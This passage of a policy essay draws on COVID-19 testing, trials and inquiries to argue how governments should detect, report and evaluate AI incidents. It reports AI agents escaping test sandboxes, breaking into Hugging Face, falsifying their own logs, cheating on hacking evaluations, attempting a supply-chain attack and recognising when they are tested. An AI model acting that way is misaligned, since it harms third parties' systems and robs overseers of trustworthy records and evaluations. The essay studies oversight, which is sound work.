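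Random sampling would be nearly useless for finding the most serious incidents, however, because they are so rare. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 100,000 records would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including even one. Finding nothing would not be very reassuring either. When reviewers find no cases in a random sample of n records, a standard approximation gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

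upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers had read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million records that Anthropic's first stage set aside and found no break-ins, the true rate across the full set could still have been as high as 0.03%, or about 140,000 records.

A developer would therefore need both sampling, to measure common, minor misbehaviour, and targeted searches, to look for break-ins. It could also test its searches by planting copies of known incidents among the records and counting how many the searches find. Laboratories check their tests similarly, by running samples whose results they already know.

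All this depends on accurate records, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified some of theirs, so reviewers would need logs that the models could not alter. Reading customers' conversations would raise privacy objections, which is a reason to start with records of a developer's own tests and internal use.

### Near misses

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, one team observed models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity during a test, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took a compromised internal service offline and made repairs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the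 intrusion began the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In this case, people noticed the first signs, but the information did not reach those who later had to decide whether testing could safely continue. No rule required the people who noticed the signs to tell anyone outside the company.

Other industries have reporting schemes for such events. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

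An AI reporting scheme could require developers to file a report whenever a model gets past a barrier they relied on, even if no one is harmed. OpenAI's observation in late May would have qualified. If OpenAI had sent other developers a short warning then, Anthropic might have searched its records in June instead of July, and having to describe the matter to an outsider might have led OpenAI's managers to take it more seriously. The warning might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI restarted its tests even though it knew about the 5 July compromise. None of the three laws clearly requires developers to report near misses.

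### Burden, secrecy and looking away

The usual objection to wider reporting is the burden. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The concern is fair. If Anthropic had reported everything its first-stage scan selected, the state would have received 9.2 million records and learned of no new serious incidents. But the volume depends on how lawmakers define an incident. They could require a short, prompt notice when a model escapes a test, and ask for a monthly count of minor misbehaviour. The developer would have to investigate an escape anyway, so the notice would add little work.

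Companies also worry that a report could reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers or trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected by its models, partly at their request. California's law addresses these concerns by exempting incident reports from public records requests. According to the statute text published by Counsel Stack, officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must consider trade secrets and security when they do.

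Other developers are not on that list, although they are the most likely to have the same fault. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents it receives, according to CalMatters (2025). The report may help legislators, but it could come too late for a company whose models are already getting out of their tests. An agency could send other developers an anonymous description of an incident within days, as NASA does for airlines when a hazard is urgent.

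The hardest problem is that a developer can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Developers that look for incidents and publish what they find take a legal risk. After OpenAI's disclosures, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*), and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The two companies the Commission was questioning in November had both published accounts of their own incidents. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed that other developers' silence did not show that they had had no incidents, and Meta disclosed one within weeks.

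Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating prompt reports leniently, as aviation regulators do. Leniency is easier to justify for near misses than when a company's model has damaged someone else's systems, where Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police might reasonably object. Lawmakers could also require developers to monitor their models and keep the records, so that a company could not excuse a late report by saying it had never checked. A US bill introduced after the intrusion would require incident reports and preserved records, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026).

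Someone outside the company would still have to check. OpenAI chose to let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the intrusion, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. California has no independent audits of this kind under SB 53, and the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". An agency with the right to draw its own random sample of a developer's records could at least find out whether a company that reported no incidents had been looking for them.

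## Testing and expert advice: what they imply for AI evaluation agencies

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases on 20 January 2020. By the end of February, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people and the United States a few thousand at most, although the United States had many more laboratories. American scientists knew how to make a test, but rules about who could make and run one held them back.

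### One test in the United States, several in South Korea

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test in January. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use, and CDC began sending kits to state and local public health laboratories. Within days, many of these laboratories found that the kits reacted to samples containing no virus. CDC's scientists later traced the fault to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another.

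University and hospital laboratories could have replaced the kit quickly, since many of them make their own tests for other diseases. But the emergency declaration that let FDA authorise CDC's test also meant that other laboratories needed FDA's permission to use theirs. FDA did not relax this rule until 29 February. Until then, most samples went to CDC in Atlanta, which rationed testing mainly to people who had travelled to China or had contact with a known case, so doctors could hardly look for the virus spreading within American cities.

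South Korea had learned about testing bottlenecks in 2015, when a returning traveller started an outbreak of MERS that infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the country created an emergency procedure for approving privately made tests. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed COVID-19 cases in the country, officials met with about twenty companies, asked them for tests and promised quick approval. The regulator approved the first test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test, and a second on 12 February, which gave laboratories an alternative if either one failed.

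It is hard to say how many deaths the American delay caused, because South Korea also traced contacts aggressively. The comparison also does not show that regulators should have stopped reviewing tests, since South Korea had several suppliers and still checked their tests. In March 2020, FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first. Many were inaccurate, and FDA tightened the rules in May.

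### The British and American evaluation agencies

Britain and the United States have each made one public body mainly responsible for testing advanced AI. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

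The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. In January 2025 the government said it intended to introduce one, but a year later ministers had still not published a bill. In December 2026 the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still described it as a research organisation within the science and technology department. The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It depends on agreements with companies, and lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

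The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mandate. The mandate is to be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing, to examine capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. A commerce secretary could change this mandate again just as easily. CAISI too was set up to work through voluntary agreements, and its parent agency is not a regulator.

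Voluntary access has let the British institute test models before release and with their safeguards switched off, which is the only way to find out what a model could do for someone who removed them. Engineers may also talk more freely to a research body than to an inspector who can fine their employer. But a company that expects an embarrassing result has a strong reason to delay, and the agency could not compel access in an emergency. Neither agency needs permission to test models whose weights anyone can download.

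The two agencies can check each other's work. In 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found weaker at hacking than the leading American models. A second check helps protect against a mistake by one team, though less so if both run the same flawed test.

The British institute has had problems with its own tests, as CDC did with its contaminated kit. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its test systems. Its later investigation examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people install and trust. In July the institute had also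 reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill being tested, just as CDC's kits reacted to samples without the virus.

If a fault like this forced the institute to stop testing during an emergency, ministers would want a replacement within hours. South Korea's procedure suggests a way to provide one. The government could approve several private testers in advance, check their methods against models whose abilities it already knows, and sign contracts that cover secure computers and confidentiality. It would also need developers to agree beforehand to give those testers access, or a law requiring them to do so. Otherwise, qualified testers might have no model to test, much as American hospitals had laboratories they were not allowed to use.

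### How quickly the findings age

A COVID-19 test that worked in February 2020 could, with minor changes, still detect the virus a year later. AI tests become outdated faster. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

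The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and had no planted way in, so a model had to find weaknesses that its designers did not know about. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

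| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The result does not mean that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats limit what the test can show about a real attack, but they do much less to explain the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

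The institute's estimates of the overall pace have also become outdated. It measures the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. A minister who planned in early 2026 with the November figure would have expected the length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the February figure implied 5.9-fold growth. Even at the February rate, the length would have slightly more than doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

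An agency should therefore date every finding and say which models it covers. Policymakers should also be wary of a rule that refers to a named test, since models may pass the test before the rule takes effect. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, but published the result about two weeks after the release. Officials may have known the result earlier, but hospitals and power companies that wanted to improve their defences did not.

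Private testers also help here, because their tests may still be hard when the public agency's is not. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. Someone who saw only the Zero Energy result might overestimate what the model could break into.

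### RECOVERY and evidence made during a crisis

Testing can establish that a threat exists, but officials also have to find out which responses work. In March 2020 doctors were giving COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine and other drugs with little evidence that any of them helped. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. The first patient joined on 19 March, nine days after the researchers drafted the trial protocol.

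Part of the work had been done years earlier. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, Britain's public funder of health research paid for several studies that researchers designed and then put on hold until the next pandemic. One was a trial of low-dose dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in hospital patients with influenza. Wei Shen Lim, the doctor who led it, joined the RECOVERY team. The National Health Service also had research staff in hospitals across the country, and the team asked little of them. They filled in a short online form, and the main outcome was whether the patient had died within 28 days.

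On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. They had given it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received the usual care alone:

| Patients at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |

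The drug prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors could hardly have worked this out from their own patients. Earlier in June, the same trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths.

The trial also had to be large. When two groups have a similar death rate p and contain n1 and n2 patients, chance alone typically produces a difference between them of about

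√(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

With RECOVERY's numbers, the standard error is 1.15 percentage points, well below the 2.8-point difference the trial found across all patients. In a trial a tenth of the size, the standard error would have been 3.6 points, too large to distinguish the benefit from chance. Hundreds of small trials run elsewhere in 2020 had this problem.

Comparable trials of restrictions were scarce, and no national government randomised a lockdown. Researchers in Bangladesh randomly chose which of 600 villages received free masks and encouragement to wear them, and found a modest fall in infections with symptoms. In England, a trial in about 200 schools compared daily testing of pupils' contacts with sending them home. A trial of reopening gyms in Oslo recorded almost no infections in either group, because the virus was then rare in the city.

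Politics was one reason. A minister can defend a new drug trial more easily than a lottery that closes schools in one town and leaves them open in the next. There is also a statistical obstacle. A restriction affects everyone in an area, so researchers have to randomise areas, and people in the same area tend to have similar outcomes. If each area has m people, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between areas, a trial with n people is worth only about

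n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people randomised one by one. Suppose a government randomised ten regions of a million people each. Even if ρ were as low as 0.001, those ten million people would be worth about 10,000. Researchers could have improved on this by using hundreds of small districts, but nobody had a hibernating protocol for such a trial or the agreement of mayors to take part.

An evaluation agency could prepare trials of AI safeguards in the same way. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and proposes a filter to block requests to find them. The agency could randomly assign testers to attack the model with or without the filter and compare how often each group succeeds. It would need to have the attack tasks, isolated computers, trained testers and an agreement with the developer ready beforehand. RECOVERY took almost three months to produce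 its first result, but a filter trial could take days, because the agency can run many copies of a model at once, and half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours or less.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 the British institute reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. If a model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, a trial could make a safeguard look stronger than it is. The agency would have to disguise its tasks or compare the results with records of ordinary use.

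The harsher measures would be about as hard to evaluate as lockdowns were. A government that cut off a whole industry's access to a model could not easily tell what would have happened otherwise. It might still learn something if it lifted the ban for companies in random order.

### SAGE and Sweden's Public Health Agency

Even with good evidence, ministers still have to decide what to do. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brought together government scientists and outside academics under the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett praised SAGE for providing high-quality advice "at extreme pace". She mostly criticised how ministers used it. The government never gave SAGE clear objectives, and the group had to cover a very wide range of subjects for a very long time.

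The lack of objectives matters because scientists cannot recommend a policy without knowing its purpose. If ministers want to keep hospitals from overflowing, they can let infections rise until beds start to run short, but if they want as few deaths as possible, they should act much earlier. Scientists could use the same epidemic model to support either policy. Advisers who do not know the government's aim must either guess it or limit themselves to forecasts, which a minister may mistake for recommendations.

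Ministers also repeatedly said they were "following the science". Hallett found that this gave the false impression that they decided solely on SAGE's advice, and that some of the experts suffered appalling abuse and threats as a result. The phrase was also untrue, since SAGE proposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September 2020 and the government did not impose one. Ministers were entitled to disagree, because they also had to consider jobs and schools, and SAGE's remit did not include economics, but the slogan made it harder to see that they had made a choice.

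Sweden gave its experts a more formal role. The Swedish constitution bars ministers from telling an agency how to apply the law in a particular case, and by custom governments rely heavily on agencies' expertise. The Public Health Agency therefore set the direction of the response in 2020, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face. This had advantages, because the agency could speak consistently and had less reason than a politician to follow opinion polls.

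The weakness of Sweden's reliance on its public health agency was that nobody inside the government was responsible for challenging the agency's advice. Twenty-two Swedish scientists attacked its approach in a newspaper in April 2020, but they had no formal part in the decisions. Sweden's commission objected that one person, the agency's director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments the government relied on. It wanted ministers to take the lead and seek advice more widely. This criticism of the arrangement holds whether or not the agency's strategy was right.

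The British institute resembles SAGE more than the Swedish agency, because it advises but does not decide. After the Zero Energy test, it made a technical judgement when it supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. But whether Britain should ask OpenAI to withdraw a model, or warn hospitals first, depends on how ministers weigh the harm an attack could do against the model's benefits, which include helping defenders find flaws. If the institute answered such questions for them, it would soon be in SAGE's position.

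Ministers could avoid some of this by telling the agency what they want to prevent. To help stop unskilled people from attacking hospitals, the agency would test the public version of a model with its safeguards on, while to prepare for the theft of a model, it would test with the safeguards off. Both tests are sound, but a minister who mixed up the results could panic or relax without cause. The agency's staff would also need relief in a long crisis, because the same people would be testing each new model and advising ministers.

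The case for relying on experts is stronger in AI than it was in public health. Many ministers have some idea of what a hospital does, but hardly any could judge whether a model had cheated on a test. If a dangerous model might spread within hours, there may also be no time for a second committee. A government could let the agency order brief, limited measures, such as delaying a release by a few days, while ministers consider anything longer. The government should also name outside scientists in advance to look for mistakes in the agency's analysis.

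### Who can check a developer

Unlike SAGE's members, who studied a virus, AI evaluators need permission from the developer of what they study. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

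METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a speedup that could shorten the time governments have to respond to each new capability. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

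Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because publishing evidence that explains how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was assessing. METR also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small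 and poorly designed staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that some of those companies' staff work in the same building as METR. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Money seems a smaller problem, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to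 August 2026. But METR could not do this kind of research if the companies stopped giving it access.

METR cannot compel anything, as its critics say. But its work is more informative than a company's assessment of itself, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice and readers can see where evidence is missing. Its work is weakest where Anthropic has the most to lose, because Anthropic decides what to redact.

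Outside evaluators also depend on a developer's employees being willing to talk to them. A company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, even if they mean well, so engineers who do not know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator will probably say less. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with evaluators on written rules for what staff may share, and by letting someone other than the employee's manager settle disputes.

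Government inspectors would have a more secure position than today's embedded evaluators. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed placing auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and regularly interviewing developers' employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot remove them.

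Public employment does not guarantee independence either. In 2020 political appointees in the US health department tried to alter CDC's scientific reports on COVID-19. Sweden had the opposite problem, because ministers hardly questioned the public health agency. A government could use its evaluation agency and outside groups to check each other. If the agency had a legal right to read what a developer redacts, its security-cleared staff could examine the evidence that METR was not allowed to publish. They could then state publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions, without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

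## Deciding when to act, change course and stop

When an evaluator warns ministers about a threat, the ministers have to decide whether to act at once or wait for better evidence. In early 2020 British ministers mostly waited. The best-known figure from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry is an estimate that the last week of waiting led to about 23,000 more deaths in England.

### The lost month

SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, according to the second volume of Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). Hallett thought the warning signs were clear once scientists realised that the virus had spread abroad and was making many more people seriously ill in China than the official figures showed. Ministers should then have acted faster, but February passed without much urgency. Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency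 committee, on the virus until 2 March. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

Hallett thought ministers should have used February to work out how they would impose and lift strict restrictions, though she did not argue that they should have locked the country down that month. None of the four governments did this planning, so in March they ordered a lockdown without having seriously examined what it would do to schoolchildren, workers or vulnerable people.

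Scientists were partly responsible for the delay. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's finding that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised against restrictions until infections were nearer their peak. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, responded to her report by saying that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing". The scientists' advice had changed by mid-March, and the government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a lockdown on 23 March.

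### The one-week estimate

The figure of 23,000 comes from a model by researchers at Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, divided the population of each English region by age and stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital patients. They fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then ran it again with different dates for the first lockdown:

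| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The difference between the first two rows is 23,000 deaths, or roughly 48%. Given the range in the first row, the difference could have been from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

The estimate covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. The Office for Statistics Regulation confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who gave the inquiry evidence based on the model, that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The summary of Hallett's report had attributed the whole saving to an earlier lockdown.

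Simple arithmetic gives a larger saving. If cases double every 3.5 days, they double twice in a week:

2^(7/3.5) = 4

If the government had taken all the same measures a week earlier, the epidemic would have been a quarter of the size at each stage, and about 75% fewer people would have died.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a model not much more complicated than this. They estimated that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day under the voluntary measures, then fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. At 21% a day, cases rise 3.8-fold in a week. In the model, starting both sets of measures a week earlier cut confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000. The time in lockdown needed to reach the same low number of new cases also fell from 69 days to 35.

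Care homes probably explain much of the gap between 74% and 48%. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to cases, although they cautioned that care homes had something like a separate epidemic. Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and estimated that infections there kept rising after the lockdown began. Care homes accounted for 28% of deaths. If none of those deaths had been avoidable and all other deaths had fallen by 74%, the total would have fallen by 53%. But some care home deaths would have been avoided, because a smaller epidemic outside would have carried the virus into fewer homes. Care homes are also unlikely to explain the whole gap because the two models used different data and end dates.

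Arnold and colleagues' growth rates also show why it matters which measures start earlier. At 6% a day, cases rise only 1.5-fold in a week, so if the government had ordered a lockdown on 16 March instead of giving advice, later infections would have been about a third lower. To get the three-quarters reduction, it would also have had to start the voluntary measures earlier.

### Were infections already falling?

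In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) used published data on the delay between infection and death, typically three to four weeks, to estimate from daily deaths how many people had caught fatal infections on each earlier day. He found that fatal infections in Britain were probably falling before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, they started to fall only a day or two later.

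Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, then rebuilt the Imperial model. The original allowed the trend in transmission to change only at 12 points, which the modellers had set at the dates of government announcements or measures. Wood and Wit replaced this with a smooth curve that could change at any time to fit the data, and corrected two assumptions about how long stages of the disease lasted. In their version, each infected person was infecting fewer than one other on average some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates, but not that lockdowns had no effect.

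Other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, argued that Hallett's use of the number presented speculative modelling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average, and a study that found excess mortality was no lower in countries that acted earlier.

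Connah replies that Hallett's finding did not rest on one model. This is reasonable but not decisive, since some of the witnesses may have had the same models in mind.

A better reply is that the case for acting earlier holds even if Wood is right. If infections were falling before 24 March, the most likely reason is that people had already changed their behaviour, partly because of the advice on 16 March. The same change a week earlier would still have saved many lives. Wood's finding is a stronger objection to legally requiring people to stay at home, and Hallett herself thought that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

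The international comparisons are weak evidence about timing because governments often acted in response to outbreaks that were already bad. This is also why school closures seemed to go with higher mortality. A separate model of the island of Ireland, *Estimating time-dependent contact*, suggested that earlier lockdowns would have reduced hospital admissions in most cases. The exception was the second lockdown, where moving the date by seven days had no clear effect. People had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

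Acting a week earlier would very likely have saved thousands of lives in England's first wave, but the estimate of 23,000 could easily be wrong by 10,000 in either direction. It is much less clear how many of those lives depended on compulsory measures.

### Sweden's strategy

Sweden is the obvious place to look for an answer, although its response was not entirely voluntary. In March 2020 the government banned gatherings of more than 500 people and then of more than 50. Universities and schools for older teenagers switched to remote teaching, and from 1 April nursing homes could not admit visitors. But shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open, and the authorities mostly advised people to work from home, keep their distance and stay in if they felt ill.

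The Swedish commission thought it was right to rely mainly on advice, and was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. But it thought the government should have used compulsory measures briefly in the first weeks. It thought people returning from affected areas, including the many Swedes who had been on skiing holidays in the Alps, should have quarantined at home, and that the government should have closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor venues for a time in March.

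Sweden's death toll looks high or low depending on the years and countries compared. In 2020 it had nearly 8% more deaths than its recent average, compared with 18% more in Spain, about 1% more in Denmark and Finland, and no excess in Norway. Over 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe by several common measures. Its Nordic neighbours had more excess deaths in 2022, which narrowed or closed the gap, depending on how statisticians estimate expected deaths.

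This is good evidence that a rich country could avoid a general lockdown without suffering one of Europe's worst death tolls, but it does not show that the deaths of spring 2020 were unavoidable. Sweden's neighbours postponed many infections until after most people had been vaccinated, and some of the Swedes who died in the first wave would probably have lived if their government had done the same.

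The economic comparison has a similar problem. Wood notes that Sweden's economy shrank by about 2.9% in 2020 and Britain's by 9.9%. But Denmark, Finland and Norway also had mild recessions, although their rules were stricter at first, so Sweden's lighter restrictions cannot be the only reason its economy shrank less than Britain's.

### False alarms in 1976 and 2009

Most reviewers of the COVID-19 response naturally conclude that governments should have acted sooner, because they are studying a threat that turned out to be real. Suppose officials ignore ten equally alarming warnings, and a pandemic follows only one of them. An inquiry into the pandemic will find that officials ignored a warning, but there may be no inquiry into the nine they were right to ignore.

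In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an American army base, and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, starting in October. The virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme in December because the vaccine had caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal nerve disorder, in about one in 100,000 people who received it.

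Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the US health department in 1978. They thought officials had been right to take the virus seriously, but criticised them for treating whether to make a vaccine and whether to use it as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether anyone outside Fort Dix fell ill. Officials also failed to agree in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

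The 2009 influenza pandemic was much milder than governments had feared. That July, British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK, where 457 people eventually died. Deirdre Hine, who led an independent review, put the cost of the response at about £1.2 billion and judged the response proportionate given what ministers knew at the time. She also found that one of the two main vaccine contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate to avoid buying doses it no longer needed.

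In both cases preparing was sensible, and the avoidable harm came from commitments that officials could not easily reverse.

### A rule for precautions

The simplest rule for deciding whether to take a precaution compares its cost with the loss it would probably prevent. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. The government should act if

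p × L > C

L includes only the loss that acting now would prevent but acting later would not. If cases double every 3.5 days, L includes most of the damage from waiting a week. If a threat is barely growing, L is small even when the threat is serious.

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model, and tests suggest a 5% chance that it would let unskilled people shut down hospital computers. If the danger is real, a release would cause £5 billion of damage. Cancelling the model would cost £2 billion and prevent an expected £250 million of damage (5% of £5 billion), so it is not worthwhile. Cancelling would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40%.

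Now suppose the developer can pause for a week at a cost of £100 million, and testers can use the week to find out for certain whether the danger is real. The developer would then cancel the model only if it had to. If c is the cost of the pause, pausing is worthwhile when

p × (L − C) > c

| | Cancel now | Pause for a week, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | £2 billion | £100 million |
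| Expected benefit at p = 5% | £250 million | £150 million |
| Worthwhile if p is above | 40% | 3.3% |

At a probability of 5%, the pause is worthwhile but the cancellation is far from it. Nineteen out of twenty such pauses would prove unnecessary. The twenty pauses would cost £2 billion in total and the one justified cancellation another £2 billion, but together they would prevent £5 billion of damage. A government that followed this rule would often look as if it had overreacted.

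The benefit of the pause depends on how people use it. If the testers could detect only half of the dangerous models, the expected benefit would fall to £75 million, less than the pause costs. The same reasoning supports Hallett's view that ministers could have gained time at little expense in February 2020 by planning restrictions and expanding testing. Those steps were worth taking even if a serious British epidemic was unlikely, whereas a national lockdown needed much stronger evidence.

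Whether the harm is reversible also matters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if testers find a problem later. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the case for testing before release is much stronger.

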